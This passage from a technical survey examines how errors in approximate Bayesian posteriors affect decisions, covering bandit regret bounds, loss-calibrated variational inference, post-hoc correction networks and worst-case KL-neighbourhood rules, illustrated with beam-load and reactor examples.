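A larger simulation tested two practical methods on 50 arms over 3,000 steps. One was the factorized Gaussian with the lowest KL(q‖p). The other was ensemble sampling, which here kept five randomly perturbed models and acted on one of them at random at each step. Forced exploration, with probability 50/n at step n, lowered the cumulative regret of both.

The factorized fit is very narrow in this problem because the arms are strongly correlated. The average correlation between two arms under the prior is about 0.75, and the other 49 arms almost determine any one of them. Before any rewards arrive, the variance of an arm's average is about 0.33 under p but about 0.002 under q. An agent sampling from q therefore acts as if it already knew each arm's average almost exactly.

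### Limiting the error in both directions

Since each direction of KL allows a different failure, another remedy is to limit both. Huang, Lam and colleagues (2022), in *Generalized Bayesian Upper Confidence Bound with Approximate Inference for Bandit Problems*, prove a regret bound under this condition for arms whose rewards are 0 or 1. If KL(q‖p) and KL(p‖q) both stay below a constant, however large, for every arm at every step, cumulative regret grows no faster than √T times a power of log T.

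The result applies to a different decision rule from Thompson sampling. For each arm, the agent computes a high quantile of q, a level that the arm's average reward probably does not exceed, and it chooses the arm with the highest quantile. An arm with few trials has a wide distribution and therefore a high quantile, so the agent tries it. The usual version of this rule uses a quantile of about 1 − 1/n at step n. Huang and colleagues use about 1 − 1/√n because an error in q distorts extreme quantiles more. At step 10,000, this is the 99th percentile instead of the 99.99th.

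A large constant error is tolerable because the exact posteriors for the two arms become narrower and further apart in relative terms as evidence accumulates. If q confused the arms, at least one of the divergences would eventually exceed any fixed limit. But the guarantee is of little use for runs of practical length. The power of log T is at least five, so even if the remaining constant is 1, the bound on wrong choices exceeds the total number of steps until T passes 10¹⁵. In simulations with two arms, the rule did well without the logarithmic term. The simulations also included cases where KL(p‖q) alone was limited and both this rule and Thompson sampling had linear regret.

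*Bayesian Bandit Algorithms with Approximate Inference in Stochastic Linear Bandits* (Huang, Lam and Zhang, 2024) extends the idea to Thompson sampling in linear bandits, where each option has known features and its average reward is a weighted sum of them with unknown weights. The condition on q is that M_α, the average of (p/q)^α over q from the section on tails, must be bounded for one value of α above 1 and one below 0. The first bound prevents q from giving far too little probability to anything likely under p, and the second prevents q from giving far too much probability to anything unlikely under p.

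Cumulative regret then grows with √T, up to logarithms, as it does with the exact posterior, but with a larger constant. One factor in the bound is the reciprocal of the probability that a sample is optimistic enough to make the agent explore. For a Gaussian posterior, that probability is 0.159. If the chi-square divergence is at most 2, the theorem guarantees only that it is at least 0.0084 under q, so the factor in the bound is about 19 times larger.

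This demanding condition fails if q excludes any region that p allows, as in the fertilizer example. It also fails if q is Gaussian and p has the heavier tails of a Student-t distribution, because M_α is then infinite for every α above 1. Huang and colleagues also tested a fast approximation that ignores correlations between the weights, and its regret was similar to that of exact sampling. But their simulation offered ten new options with random features at every step, so the agent could hardly avoid learning about all the weights.

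### Errors that shrink as evidence accumulates

A method that becomes more accurate over time avoids the problem of constant error. Jorge, Dimitrakakis and Basu (2024), in *Isoperimetry is All We Need*, study this in reinforcement learning, where actions change the state of the environment as well as the evidence. The agent draws one model of the environment from its approximate posterior, works out the best plan for that model, and follows the plan for an episode of H steps. Let ε be the smaller of the two KL divergences between p and q, and let B be the largest possible average reward of a step. The extra expected loss in the episode is then at most a constant times

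HB√ε

The square root resembles the one in the KL bound for a single decision. Ignoring the constant, if ε is 0.01 in every episode, the total over 10,000 episodes is 1,000 HB. If ε is 0.01/n in episode n, the total is about 20 HB. An error that falls in proportion to 1/n adds a total loss that grows with the square root of the number of episodes, so an agent whose regret would grow with √T under the exact posterior keeps that rate.

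A shrinking error also prevents the fertilizer trap. If the divergence can be at most 1/n nats at step n, that bound falls below 0.01 nats after about 100 steps, and q can then no longer exclude the additive.

Jorge and colleagues use Langevin sampling to reduce the error. The algorithm starts from some value of θ and repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that increases log p, adding Gaussian noise each time. With more and smaller steps, the distribution of the result gets closer to p. A variational fit usually can't get arbitrarily close to p, because its family of distributions limits its accuracy. However, each episode of Langevin sampling requires more steps than the last, and so more computation.

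Their results also require a smooth posterior that satisfies a log-Sobolev inequality, which limits how hard it is for a random walk to move between regions of high probability. The condition allows several peaks, but if they are far apart, like those in the reactor example, the walk can need a very large number of steps. To obtain √T regret, Jorge and colleagues also need the posterior to concentrate at a steady rate as evidence arrives. They prove this for log-concave posteriors, whose log density curves downwards everywhere, and for overlapping mixtures of such posteriors, but only conjecture it for more general cases.

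Earlier Langevin methods for bandits run a new series of steps after each reward, because each reward changes the posterior. *Rethinking Langevin Thompson Sampling from A Stochastic Approximation Perspective* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) replaces this series with a single noisy step. The weight of each step falls as the agent collects more rewards from that arm, so the noise averages out. To choose an arm, the agent adds Gaussian noise to its current estimates, with less noise for arms it has tried more often. If the reward model is smooth and log-concave, cumulative regret over T rounds with K arms grows no faster than √(KT), up to logarithmic factors. The method doesn't try to match the exact posterior at each step, so the proof needs no limit on the divergence between p and q.

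Neural networks rarely meet these conditions. In *Kernel-based guarantees for nonlinear parametric models in Bayesian optimization*, Oliveira (2026) analyses a method in which the agent retrains a network at every step from a new random starting point, with a penalty for moving far from that point, and then chooses the option the network rates highest. The random starting points replace posterior samples because they make the network's ratings vary most where there is little data.

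Cumulative regret again grows with √T, up to logarithmic factors. The proof assumes a finite set of options with a single best one, a network that can represent the true rewards exactly, and training that finds the best fit. It also assumes that starting points close to the truth are sufficiently common. In a test with 41 options and 300 steps, the agent chose the best option repeatedly in most of the ten runs, but rarely or never in some.

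## Loss-calibrated inference: fitting the approximation to the decision

An agent can reduce regret by making q more accurate everywhere, but that may take more computation than the agent has available. Loss-calibrated inference allows q to be wrong somewhere, but includes the loss in the fitting objective so that the errors fall where they harm the decision least.

### The ideal objective

Lacoste-Julien and colleagues start from the objective an agent would use if it could. Among all the distributions q in some simple family, it should pick the one whose Bayes action has the lowest expected loss under the exact posterior:

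minimize R_p(a_q) over q

This is the same as minimizing regret, because R_p(a_p) does not depend on q. But computing R_p requires averaging over p, and an agent that could do that would take a_p and would not need q.

The ideal fit can take a lot of computation even when the exact posterior has a formula. Lacoste-Julien and colleagues show this for Gaussian process regression, which uses a probability distribution over functions to predict an output at new inputs from N observations. Under squared error, regret is a quadratic function of the error in the mean of q, with weights that depend on where the agent will make its predictions. KL(q‖p) is also quadratic in that error, but its weights do not depend on those locations. Minimizing regret and minimizing KL(q‖p) therefore give different approximations when q cannot match the exact mean.

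To save time, practitioners often let only k of the N coefficients in the mean be nonzero. Finding the version with the lowest KL(q‖p) then takes on the order of k³ + Nk² operations. Lacoste-Julien and colleagues found no way to find the version with the lowest regret in fewer than about N³ operations, the same as exact inference. With 10,000 observations and 100 nonzero coefficients, N³ is roughly 10,000 times as large as k³ + Nk².

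### A bound the agent can compute

Their practical method replaces the loss with a utility

U(θ, a) = M − L(θ, a)

where M is a constant larger than any possible loss, so that U is always positive. Let G_p(a) be the expected utility of action a under p. Multiplying and dividing by q inside the integral gives

log G_p(a) = log ∫ q(θ) [p(θ) U(θ, a) / q(θ)] dθ

The logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms (Jensen's inequality), so

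log G_p(a) ≥ E_q[log U(θ, a)] − KL(q‖p)

where E_q is an average over q. The agent can evaluate the right-hand side up to the constant log p(D), which is the same for every q and every action. It then alternates between two steps:

1. Keep the action fixed and choose the q that makes the right-hand side largest.
2. Keep q fixed and choose the action with the highest average of log U under q.

Neither step can lower the bound, and the agent stops when the action no longer changes. The procedure is a form of the expectation-maximization algorithm, which statisticians use to fit models with unobserved variables.

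The gap between the two sides of the inequality is KL(q‖p̃), where

p̃(θ) = p(θ) U(θ, a) / G_p(a)

is the utility-tilted posterior. It has more probability than p where action a does well and less where a does badly. The first step therefore fits q to p̃ instead of p.

The constant M doesn't change which action is best, but it controls how strong the tilt is. If losses run from 0 to 100 and M is 101, utilities run from 1 to 101, and the tilt favours the best outcomes over the worst by 101 to 1. If M is 10,000, utilities run from 9,900 to 10,000, and the tilt favours the best outcomes by only about 1%. As M grows, p̃ approaches p and the method becomes ordinary variational inference.

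The second step maximizes the average of log U rather than U, so the resulting action may not be the Bayes action under q. When M is much larger than the losses, log(1 − L/M) is close to −L/M, and Lacoste-Julien and colleagues use this approximation to simplify both steps. The first step then minimizes KL(q‖p) + R_q(a)/M, and the second takes the ordinary Bayes action a_q. This version is usually easier to compute, but it may no longer improve a valid bound.

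### The first experiment

Lacoste-Julien and colleagues tested the simplified version on classification with Gaussian processes. They generated 100 datasets, each with 15 inputs between 0 and 1 labeled "yes" or "no". The loss for a missed "yes" was always 1, while the loss for a false "yes" ranged from 1 down to 0.05, which gave five decision thresholds from 0.5 to 0.05. The 1,000 test inputs came from one of three ranges: 0 to 1 (the training range), 0.2 to 1.2, or 0.5 to 1.5.

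The experiment compared a Laplace approximation, a loss-calibrated fit and expectation propagation. Each method's score was its regret divided by the regret of always choosing the opposite of the best label, so 0 is optimal and 1 is the worst possible. The table gives the results for test inputs from the training range.

| Decision threshold | Laplace | Loss-calibrated | Expectation propagation |
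|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0009 | 0.0009 | 0.0005 |
| 0.39 | 0.0008 | 0.0008 | 0.0005 |
| 0.275 | 0.0025 | 0.0022 | 0.0020 |
| 0.16 | 0.0099 | 0.0084 | 0.0011 |
| 0.05 | 0.1891 | 0.1890 | 0.0033 |

The Laplace fit is nearly optimal when the two mistakes are equally bad, but its regret is about 200 times higher at a threshold of 0.05, and calibration removes almost none of that regret. Across all 15 combinations of threshold and test range, the calibrated fit did better than the Laplace fit in nine, worse in four and the same in two. Its largest relative gain was 26%, at a threshold of 0.275 with test inputs from 0.2 to 1.2.

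Part of the reason is that the calibrated method also used a Laplace approximation, applied to p̃ instead of p. The Laplace approximation tends to make the same errors about the shape of p̃ as it does about p. Expectation propagation ignores the loss but was already known to fit this kind of posterior well, and at the lowest threshold its regret was less than a fiftieth of either alternative's. Lacoste-Julien and colleagues concluded that calibrating expectation propagation was worth trying.

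### Refitting the two loads

The beam example from the section on tails shows what fitting an approximation to one decision can gain and lose. The beam fails if the sum of two correlated loads is too large. A precaution that costs 1 and prevents a loss of 10,000 is worth taking if the probability of failure is above 0.0001. But the factorized fit with the lowest KL(q‖p) gives each load a variance of 0.75, which leads the engineer to skip the precaution.

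Now keep the loads independent, with their exact means, and change only the variance.

| Variance of each load | KL(q‖p) | Probability of failure | Probability that the first load exceeds 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.144 | 0.000011 | 0.0000019 |
| 0.98 | 0.183 | 0.000103 | 0.000027 |
| 1.5 | 0.451 | 0.00135 | 0.00055 |
| Exact posterior (1) | 0 | 0.00135 | 0.000032 |

A variance of 0.98 is just enough for the engineer to take the precaution, and it adds only 0.04 nats to the divergence. But it leads to the wrong choice at slightly higher thresholds, such as 0.0002, the threshold when the loss is 5,000.

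A variance of 1.5 makes the variance of the sum exactly 3, so the probability of failure is exact and the engineer chooses correctly whatever the precaution costs and whatever loss it prevents. But this fit has three times the divergence of the first one, and it makes some other decisions worse. It makes the first load about 17 times too likely to exceed 4. Suppose another precaution costs 1 and prevents a loss of 10,000 if the first load exceeds 4. The engineer should skip it, but takes it under this fit, with a regret of 0.68. The fit also makes the first load 31 times too likely to exceed the second by more than 3.

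Plummer separates two problems with a family of approximations. The family may have no member that leads to an acceptable action, in which case no choice of objective can help, or it may have one only far from the current fit. The beam is an example of the second problem. Starting from the fit with variance 0.75, raising the probability of failure to the threshold takes 0.00013 nats if q may take any shape, but 0.030 nats, more than 200 times as much, if q must remain a pair of independent Gaussians. Such a family can make failure more likely only by widening or shifting the whole distribution of the loads, so the repair also affects other decisions.

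### How the updates can keep the wrong action

The refits above came from knowing the exact probability of failure. The alternating updates do not find them.

Even when q may take any shape, the final decision can depend on which action the engineer starts with. Suppose M is 10,001, just above the largest loss. If the engineer starts with the precaution, its utility is 10,000 whatever the loads are, so the tilt changes nothing, q equals p, and the precaution remains the better action. If the engineer starts by skipping it, the utility is 10,001 without a failure and 1 with one. The tilted posterior then puts the probability of failure at about 0.00000014 instead of 0.00135, and skipping looks best. The same thing happens for any M up to about 10,180.

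The engineer can avoid this by running the updates once from each action and keeping the action with the higher final bound. When q is unrestricted, each bound equals the log of the true expected utility, so the comparison selects the better action.

The comparison can also fail when the loads must be independent. When M is 20,000, the true expected utilities are 19,999 with the precaution and 19,986.5 without it, a difference of 0.0006 in logarithms. The bound is below the log of the expected utility by about 0.14 for both actions, or 230 times that difference. Only the difference between the two gaps affects the ranking, and the gap is 0.0007 larger for the precaution, which is just enough to reverse it. At this M, the updates also end at skipping the precaution from either starting point.

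Changing M doesn't repair the fit, because the tilt is in the wrong direction. The precaution has the same utility everywhere, so it produces no tilt. Skipping it has its lowest utility when the beam fails, so it tilts q away from failure. No value of M makes failure likelier under the calibrated q than under the ordinary variational fit. If M exceeds the largest loss by less than 1, the updates do end at the precaution, but only because the logarithm of a utility near zero is a very large negative number. They would end there even if the true probability of failure were 0.000011, when the precaution would not be worth taking.

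### Neural networks

Cobb, Roberts and Gal (2018), in *Loss-Calibrated Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, applied the bound to networks that use dropout. These networks switch off random units on each run, and repeated runs serve as samples from q. For each training example, the calibrated version adds a penalty to the usual training objective equal to minus the log of the expected utility of the label that currently looks best.

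The first test was an artificial diagnosis problem with some wrong labels in the training data. Patients were healthy or had moderate or severe diabetes, and the worst mistake was to call a severe case healthy. All three networks avoided calling sick patients healthy, but the standard network recognized 76% of healthy patients, the calibrated one 90%, and a network trained with extra weight on the important classes only 15%. Adding weight is the usual remedy when some mistakes are worse than others, but it also gives extra weight to wrong labels.

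The results were similar on images of handwritten digits. With clean labels, the three methods achieved about the same utility. After Cobb and colleagues randomly reassigned half of the training labels, the calibrated network did best and the weighted one did worst.

The largest test used photographs of street scenes, with 367 images for training and 233 for testing. The network labelled every pixel, and the utility function put most value on pedestrians, cyclists and cars. The table gives the average utility on the test images for two ways of choosing a label.

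| Training | Most probable label | Label with the highest expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.619 | 0.676 |
| Weighted classes | 0.633 | 0.682 |
| Loss-calibrated | 0.652 | 0.685 |

Most of the benefit comes from using the utility function to choose the label, which raises the standard network's score by 0.057 and needs no change to inference. Calibration adds another 0.009, but it is unclear whether this gain comes from an approximation better suited to the decision. Nobody can compute the exact posterior of a network with 5.5 million parameters, so regret is unknown. The calibrated network was more accurate than the standard one (82.5% against 81.1%) even when both chose the most probable label, which suggests that the penalty improved training more generally.

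### Actions that are numbers

Squared error has no upper limit, so no finite M exceeds every loss, and the original method does not apply to it. Kuśmierczyk and colleagues extended loss calibration to such cases. They first show that for a given utility function the effect of calibration is greatest when the lowest possible utility is zero, and that it fades as one adds a constant. For unbounded losses they offer two substitutes for M:

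- Run ordinary variational inference, look at the losses it produces on the training data, and set M to a high quantile of them, such as the 90th percentile. This requires the simplified objective, because U is negative for the largest losses.
- Use the utility e^(−γL), which is always positive, with γ equal to one over the same quantile. This is not a linear function of the loss, so maximizing its average can favour a different action from minimizing expected loss.

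One test used the eight schools model, a standard small example in which a factorized fit is known to do badly. The task was to estimate the effect of a coaching programme at each school, under a loss that penalized overestimates more than underestimates. Calibration reduced the average loss by 1%, measured on the data used for fitting.

In the other test, the model predicted how often 1,000 users had listened to each of 100 artists. Calibration reduced the average loss on the held-out half of the entries by 1% to 4%, depending on the loss function. Quantiles from the 50th to the 95th all worked well for setting M, and the 70th worked best. The calibrated fit took about ten times as long as the ordinary one.

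These gains are small but consistent across losses and random starting points. Neither test involved rare, very large losses, so the results provide little evidence about decisions like the beam. For such decisions, a quantile of the losses seen in training could be misleading, since the training data may contain no disasters.

### Expectation propagation with a utility factor

Morais and Pillow followed the suggestion to calibrate expectation propagation, which approximates each factor of the posterior separately. They treat the utility as one more factor and give it a Gaussian approximation like the others. The algorithm includes this factor whenever it refines the approximation to one observation, so the fit reflects where utility varies. To choose an action, the agent divides the utility factor out and uses what remains as q.

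A repeat of the 2011 experiment used 20 simulated datasets in each setting. With test inputs from the training range and a threshold of 0.05, normalized regret was 0.085 for variational inference with or without calibration, 0.0014 for expectation propagation and 0.0018 for calibrated expectation propagation. At intermediate thresholds, calibration sometimes reduced regret, in one case from 0.00012 to 0.00005. No difference between calibrated and uncalibrated versions was statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. In all 15 settings, expectation propagation had less than a fiftieth of the regret of variational inference.

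On the reactor problem, calibrated expectation propagation led to a shutdown, but loss-calibrated variational inference left the reactor running. This result is consistent with the beam example, where the utility tilt cannot make an omitted disaster more probable.

### What happens as data accumulate

Jaiswal, Honnappa and Rao (2019), in *Asymptotic Consistency of Loss-Calibrated Variational Bayes*, study what calibration does when there is a great deal of evidence. They tilt the posterior by the loss itself. Since the posterior is proportional to likelihood times prior,

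L(θ, a) p(θ | D) ∝ p(D | θ) × [L(θ, a) p(θ)]

The tilt is thus equivalent to a change of prior. The data enter only through the likelihood, and in ordinary problems the prior's influence disappears as observations accumulate.

They prove that both the ordinary variational posterior and the calibrated one concentrate on the true value of θ, and that the actions based on them end up among the best actions for that value. The theorem requires a bounded set of actions, a prior with positive density around the truth, a likelihood that becomes approximately Gaussian, and a variational family that can concentrate on the truth fast enough. The expected loss must also change continuously with θ, which rules out a loss that jumps at a threshold, like the one in the reactor problem.

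In a simulation that illustrates the result, a news vendor has to decide how many papers to stock without knowing the average demand. Across 1,000 simulated histories, the typical distance from the best order shrank quickly under both methods. The theorem therefore gives no reason to prefer the calibrated method when data are plentiful. Any advantage has to come from small samples, or from unknowns that the data barely constrain.

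In *Risk-Sensitive Variational Bayes*, Jaiswal, Honnappa and Rao (2019) treat loss calibration as one case of a wider class of methods. Under certain conditions on how expected loss changes with the action, they derive finite-sample bounds on the probability that the chosen action is far from the best one. The bounds depend on the number of observations and the KL divergence between q and the exact posterior.

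Tilting by the loss instead of the utility is more than a technicality. In their version, the agent finds for each action the q that makes

E_q[log L(θ, a)] − KL(q‖p)

largest, and then picks the action for which this maximum is smallest. The tilt moves q towards outcomes in which the action is costly. For the beam, add 1 to every loss to keep the logarithm finite, and require the loads to be independent Gaussians. The maximum is 0.55 for the precaution and 1.61 for skipping it, so the engineer takes the precaution, which is correct. The q behind the second figure puts each load near 3. It describes the loads when the beam fails, not the loads in general.

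The added constant also matters here. If it is 10 instead of 1, the figures are 2.25 for the precaution and 2.16 for skipping it, so the engineer skips it. The agent is minimizing a lower bound on the true log expected loss, so an action may look good only because its bound is loose.

### Searching for rare improvements

Loss calibration has succeeded more clearly in Bayesian optimization, which looks for the best of many options, such as molecules, by testing them one at a time. A Gaussian process represents the agent's belief about the untested options. At each step the agent tests the option with the highest expected utility. The utility is often the improvement over the best result so far.

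Problems in this field can now involve tens of thousands of tests, too many for an exact Gaussian process. A sparse approximation summarizes the agent's belief by the function's values at a limited number of points. Maus, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Approximation-Aware Bayesian Optimization*, point out that the usual fit can waste those points on regions the agent has already explored and where improvement is unlikely. In an illustration with four points, the sparse approximation fit a cluster of old data well but missed the promising region, so the agent ran its next test in the wrong place.

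Maus and colleagues add the average of log utility to the usual variational objective and choose q and the next option together. When the utility is improvement over the current best, it is zero for any option that fails to beat that best, so its logarithm is minus infinity. Adding a small constant to the utility would avoid this, but they warn that it loosens the bound and adds another number to tune. They instead replace the improvement d, cut off at zero, with log(1 + e^d), which is always positive and close to the original when d is large. On control and molecular design tasks with up to 256 dimensions and 80,000 tests, the method did better than the standard sparse approximation.

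A tilt towards high utility suits the search problem because the search depends on rare, large gains. The beam decision depends on a rare, large loss, but it can be rewritten in the same form by adding 10,000 to the utility of each action whenever the loads would break an unprotected beam. This doesn't change the difference between the actions for any value of the loads, so the best action stays the same. With M set to 2, the precaution now has a utility of 1 normally and 10,001 when it prevents a failure, and skipping always has a utility of 2. The bounds for independent loads are 1.61 for the precaution and 0.55 for skipping. The agent now chooses the action with the higher bound, which is the precaution. The result of loss-calibrated inference can therefore depend on how someone writes the utility, even when the alternatives are equivalent under exact inference.

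### When the loss is unknown or changes

Users with different losses could all share the exact posterior, but each needs a separate loss-calibrated fit. Lacoste-Julien and colleagues ran a new fit for every combination of loss and test range in their experiment. A user whose loss changes has to run inference again, and may no longer have the data.

How much this matters depends on when the agent learns the loss. Suppose the failure of the beam will cost either 5,000 or 15,000, with equal probability and independently of the loads. If the engineer must act before finding out which, one fit calibrated to the average loss of 10,000 is enough. If the engineer will find out after fitting q but before acting, q has to give the right action for both losses. The fit with variance 1.5 does this, but the fit with variance 0.98 gives the wrong action at 5,000. So if the agent knows which event will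 matter, a fit that gets the probability of that event right is safer than one that only gets a particular choice right.

For decisions with smooth losses, Plummer calculates how many features of the belief an approximation has to represent. Suppose an engineer will estimate the sum of the loads and the difference between them, under squared error. A change of ρ nats can shift the mean of a Gaussian with variance σ² by up to σ√(2ρ), which causes a regret of up to 2σ²ρ. The exact variances are 3 for the sum and 1 for the difference, so an error of 0.1 nats can cause a regret of up to 0.6 on the sum and 0.2 on the difference. If the engineer can tolerate a regret of 0.3, the approximating family must be able to correct the mean of the sum but doesn't need to correct the mean of the difference. The calculation covers small errors near a smooth optimum and doesn't apply to thresholds. Plummer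 also notes that preserving several losses at once requires stricter criteria than preserving one.

Work on prediction addresses the same problem by requiring accuracy over a whole class of losses. *Dimension-Free Decision Calibration for Nonlinear Loss Functions* (2025) calls a predictor decision calibrated if, for every loss in the class and every decision rule in another class, the loss it predicts for following the rule matches the average loss that results. For a grower who leaves the crop uncovered whenever the forecast is below some threshold, the average forecast on those nights must match the frequency of frost, and this must hold for every threshold in the class.

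If all the predicted losses are within ε of the actual ones, the rule with the lowest predicted loss has an actual loss at most 2ε above that of the best rule in the class. The proof uses the same three inequalities that bound regret for a single decision. The user can change the loss function without refitting the approximation, as long as the new one is also in the class.

*Scalable Utility-Aware Multiclass Calibration* (2025) uses a narrower condition for a single utility function. It groups cases by the utility that the user expects. The error for a group is the difference between the average utility expected and the average utility obtained, multiplied by the group's share of cases. With utilities between −1 and 1, being as wrong as possible in one case out of 1,000 adds only 0.002 to the error, so a rare disaster can have almost no effect on it.

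Both of these conditions compare predictions with outcomes over many cases, rather than q with p, so they require a record of similar decisions. An agent that faces a new kind of decision, or expects its loss to change, may do better to leave the loss out of the fit. *Goal-driven Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design for Robust Decision-Making Under Model Uncertainty* (2026) fits q by ordinary variational inference and uses the loss only afterwards, when it corrects the expected losses with importance weights.

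## Keeping the posterior and correcting the decision rule

Loss-calibrated inference has to refit q whenever the loss changes. An agent can instead keep q and change the rule that turns it into an action.

### Learning a correction from past outcomes

When the best action is a summary of the predicted outcomes, such as a mean or a quantile, an error in q can carry over to it. In *Correcting Predictions for Approximate Bayesian Inference*, Kuśmierczyk, Sakaya and Klami replace the summary with a small neural network, in three steps:

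1. Fit q by any method.
2. For each past case, draw 1,000 predictions under q and reduce them to 20 evenly spaced quantiles.
3. Train the network to turn the quantiles into an action. The training objective is the average loss on the outcomes that actually occurred, plus a penalty for departing from a_q, the best action under q.

One version of the penalty comes from refitting q to five resampled copies of the data. It lets the network depart further from a_q in cases where a_q varies more between the copies.

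On the music-listening data from the previous section, the network reduced the average loss by 7% to 24% when the loss was proportional to the error, with rates that could differ for overestimates and underestimates. Loss calibration had reduced it by 1% to 4%. A simpler correction, which only chose a different quantile of q, gave no improvement. Under squared error, the network didn't help either, and without the penalty it overfitted and did worse than a_q.

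The network was most useful when inference had failed. In one regression problem, variational inference failed badly in three of ten runs, and the network reduced the loss in those runs almost to the optimum.

Because the network learns from real outcomes, it may correct errors in the model as well as in the approximation. Kuśmierczyk and colleagues show this by fitting a straight line to data that follow a curve. Without the penalty, the network inferred each input from its quantiles and followed the curve, while a strong penalty kept it to the line. An agent that only wants good outcomes might prefer the curve, but its actions would then no longer follow from its stated model.

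Vadera, Ghosh and colleagues (2021), in *Post-hoc loss-calibration for Bayesian neural networks*, correct the predicted probabilities instead of the action. Their method needs a set of extra inputs but no outcomes. Let q(y) be the network's probability for label y at some input, a the label currently chosen, and U the utility. A second network learns corrected probabilities r(y) that maximize

E_r[log U(y, a)] − KL(r‖q)

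The method then uses r to choose the label again, and repeats. Its objective is that of loss-calibrated inference, applied to predictions instead of the network's weights.

In a test with 90 negative and 10 positive cases, a missed positive counted as a loss of 1 and a false alarm as a loss of 0.1. The correction lowered the average loss from 0.019 to 0.016 for variational inference, from 0.021 to 0.018 for a Laplace approximation, and from 0.018 to 0.017 for a sampling method. Over 100 cases, a drop of 0.003 in the average is equivalent to three fewer false alarms, and the average loss varied by about 0.01 between the ten simulated datasets. In another test on rotated photographs, the classifier could refer a hard image to an expert for a penalty, and the correction lowered the loss at every penalty tested.

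It is unclear why the correction helps. If r can take any shape, the best r is proportional to q(y) U(y, a), which shifts probability toward outcomes that suit label a. With two labels and no loss for a correct one, a correction that starts from the best labels under q therefore never changes them. The gains may come from training one network across many inputs, which smooths out errors on individual inputs. The practical advantages are clearer. A new loss requires only a new correction, and each decision takes a single run of the second network.

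Neither method offers much protection against rare disasters. The beam from the section on tails fails with probability 0.00135, so an engineer would need records of about 7,400 beams to expect ten failures. A set of 100 records would probably contain none. Skipping the precaution would then have led to no loss in any recorded case, so the first method would learn to skip it. Its penalty also favors skipping, because that is the best action under q. The second method doesn't use outcomes, so it can't learn how often beams fail.

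### The worst case within a KL distance

An agent without a record of outcomes can allow for error by being cautious. Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent proposed taking the action with the lowest worst-case expected loss over all distributions within a KL distance C of the agent's model. Watson and Holmes give a short derivation and use the same worst cases to test how stable a decision is.

Fix an action with loss L(θ). For a number λ above zero, define a tilted distribution

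q_λ(θ) = q(θ) e^(λL(θ)) / Z

where Z is the average of e^(λL) under q. The tilt raises the probability of values at which the action is costly. For any distribution r, the definition of KL divergence gives

λ E_r[L] = KL(r‖q) − KL(r‖q_λ) + log Z

When λ is chosen so that KL(q_λ‖q) equals C, the tilted distribution q_λ is the worst case in the neighbourhood. Any r in the neighbourhood has KL(r‖q) at most C, and KL(r‖q_λ) is never negative, so λ E_r[L] is at most C + log Z. The tilted distribution reaches that limit. Watson and Holmes assume bounded losses because Z may otherwise be infinite.

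For a precaution that costs c and prevents a loss B, the tilt for doing nothing multiplies the odds of the event by e^(λB). The precaution's worst case is c, because it costs c whatever happens. When C is 0.01, the beam's highest probability of failure is 0.0023, compared with 0.000011 under q and 0.00135 under the exact posterior. Skipping the precaution then has a worst-case expected loss of 23, so the engineer correctly pays 1 for the precaution.

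The cautious rule is equivalent to an ordinary threshold rule with a lower threshold. If the usual threshold is t = c/B, the cautious agent acts whenever the probability under q exceeds t′, where t′ < t and kl(t‖t′) = C.

| Usual threshold | C = 0.001 | C = 0.01 | C = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.29 |
| 0.05 | 0.041 | 0.025 | 0.0027 |
| 0.0001 | 1.7 × 10⁻⁹ | about 10⁻⁴⁸ | about 10⁻⁴³⁹ |

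A C of 0.01 halves a threshold of 0.05 but lowers a threshold of 0.0001 almost to zero. Suppose the engineer faces 1,000 other hazards, each with a probability of 10⁻¹², a loss of 10,000 and a precaution that costs 1. With C at 0.01, the engineer takes every precaution, spending 1,000 to avoid a total expected loss of 0.00001. For the beam, any C above 0.00013 would have been enough to trigger the precaution.

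The same C can also be too small when q misses part of the posterior. In the reactor example, a C of 0.1 leads the operator to shut the plant down under q₂ but not under q₁, which leaves out the second peak. The problem is worse with samples, because Watson and Holmes calculate the worst case by giving each sample from q a weight of e^(λL), and reweighting cannot add a failure if none of the samples contains one.

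When C is small, the worst case for an action is approximately

R_q(a) + √(2C) × (standard deviation of the loss under q)

so the rule penalizes actions with variable losses. Watson and Holmes illustrate this with a fictitious choice between a vaccination programme and the status quo. The status quo has a slightly lower expected loss but a more variable one, and a very small C is enough to make vaccination the better choice. They also tried random changes to the distribution, which are as likely to help an action as to harm it. Under those changes the status quo usually stayed ahead. An agent's choice of action can therefore depend on whether it expects errors in q to be unfavourable or merely random.

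### How large should the neighbourhood be?

Hansen and Sargent suggest considering how often a statistical test on the available data would mistake the original model for the worst case, or the reverse, and choosing a C that gives a plausible error rate. Watson and Holmes propose considering values of C up to the point where 1% of the samples carry 99% of the weight. That upper limit is very high, since it corresponds to at least 4.5 nats, enough to raise the probability of a one-in-a-million event to 37%.

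Robert and Rousseau (2016), in *Nonparametric Bayesian clay for robust decision bricks*, argue that C is hard to set because a KL neighbourhood is too abstract for intuition or expert knowledge to guide the choice. They accept that each distribution in the neighbourhood could be the posterior of some model and prior for the observed data. But they doubt that the worst case would be a true posterior for every possible dataset, unless the prior may depend on the data, which ordinary Bayesian updating rules out. They are also troubled that each action has its own worst case, so the beliefs used to judge an action depend partly on the action itself.

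They also show that a fixed C can give false reassurance. With a lot of data, the posterior is very narrow, and so is every distribution within KL distance C of it. Decisions then look robust even if the model is badly wrong. An approximation q that is too narrow can give the same false reassurance. If q is Gaussian and C is 0.01 nats, the mean can move by at most 0.14 of q's standard deviation. If q understates the standard deviation tenfold, the agent therefore considers a range of means only a tenth as wide as it should.

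*Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) makes the related criticism that research on robust decisions often starts from a model with strong assumptions and relaxes them only modestly. A neighbourhood of distributions around that model may therefore leave out the true distribution, even if the neighbourhood is wide enough to justify a precaution against a one-in-a-trillion hazard.

In *Rejoinder*, Watson and Holmes (2017) stand by the central idea of their approach. They had already conceded most of the point about the size of C in their original paper, which says that calibrating the KL divergence "remains an open problem". That paper also partly answers the worry about different worst cases, because it shows that an agent can compare two actions under the same distribution by tilting q according to the difference between their losses. They also recommend applying the neighbourhood only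 to the unknowns that affect the loss, which leaves fewer ways for it to include something absurd.

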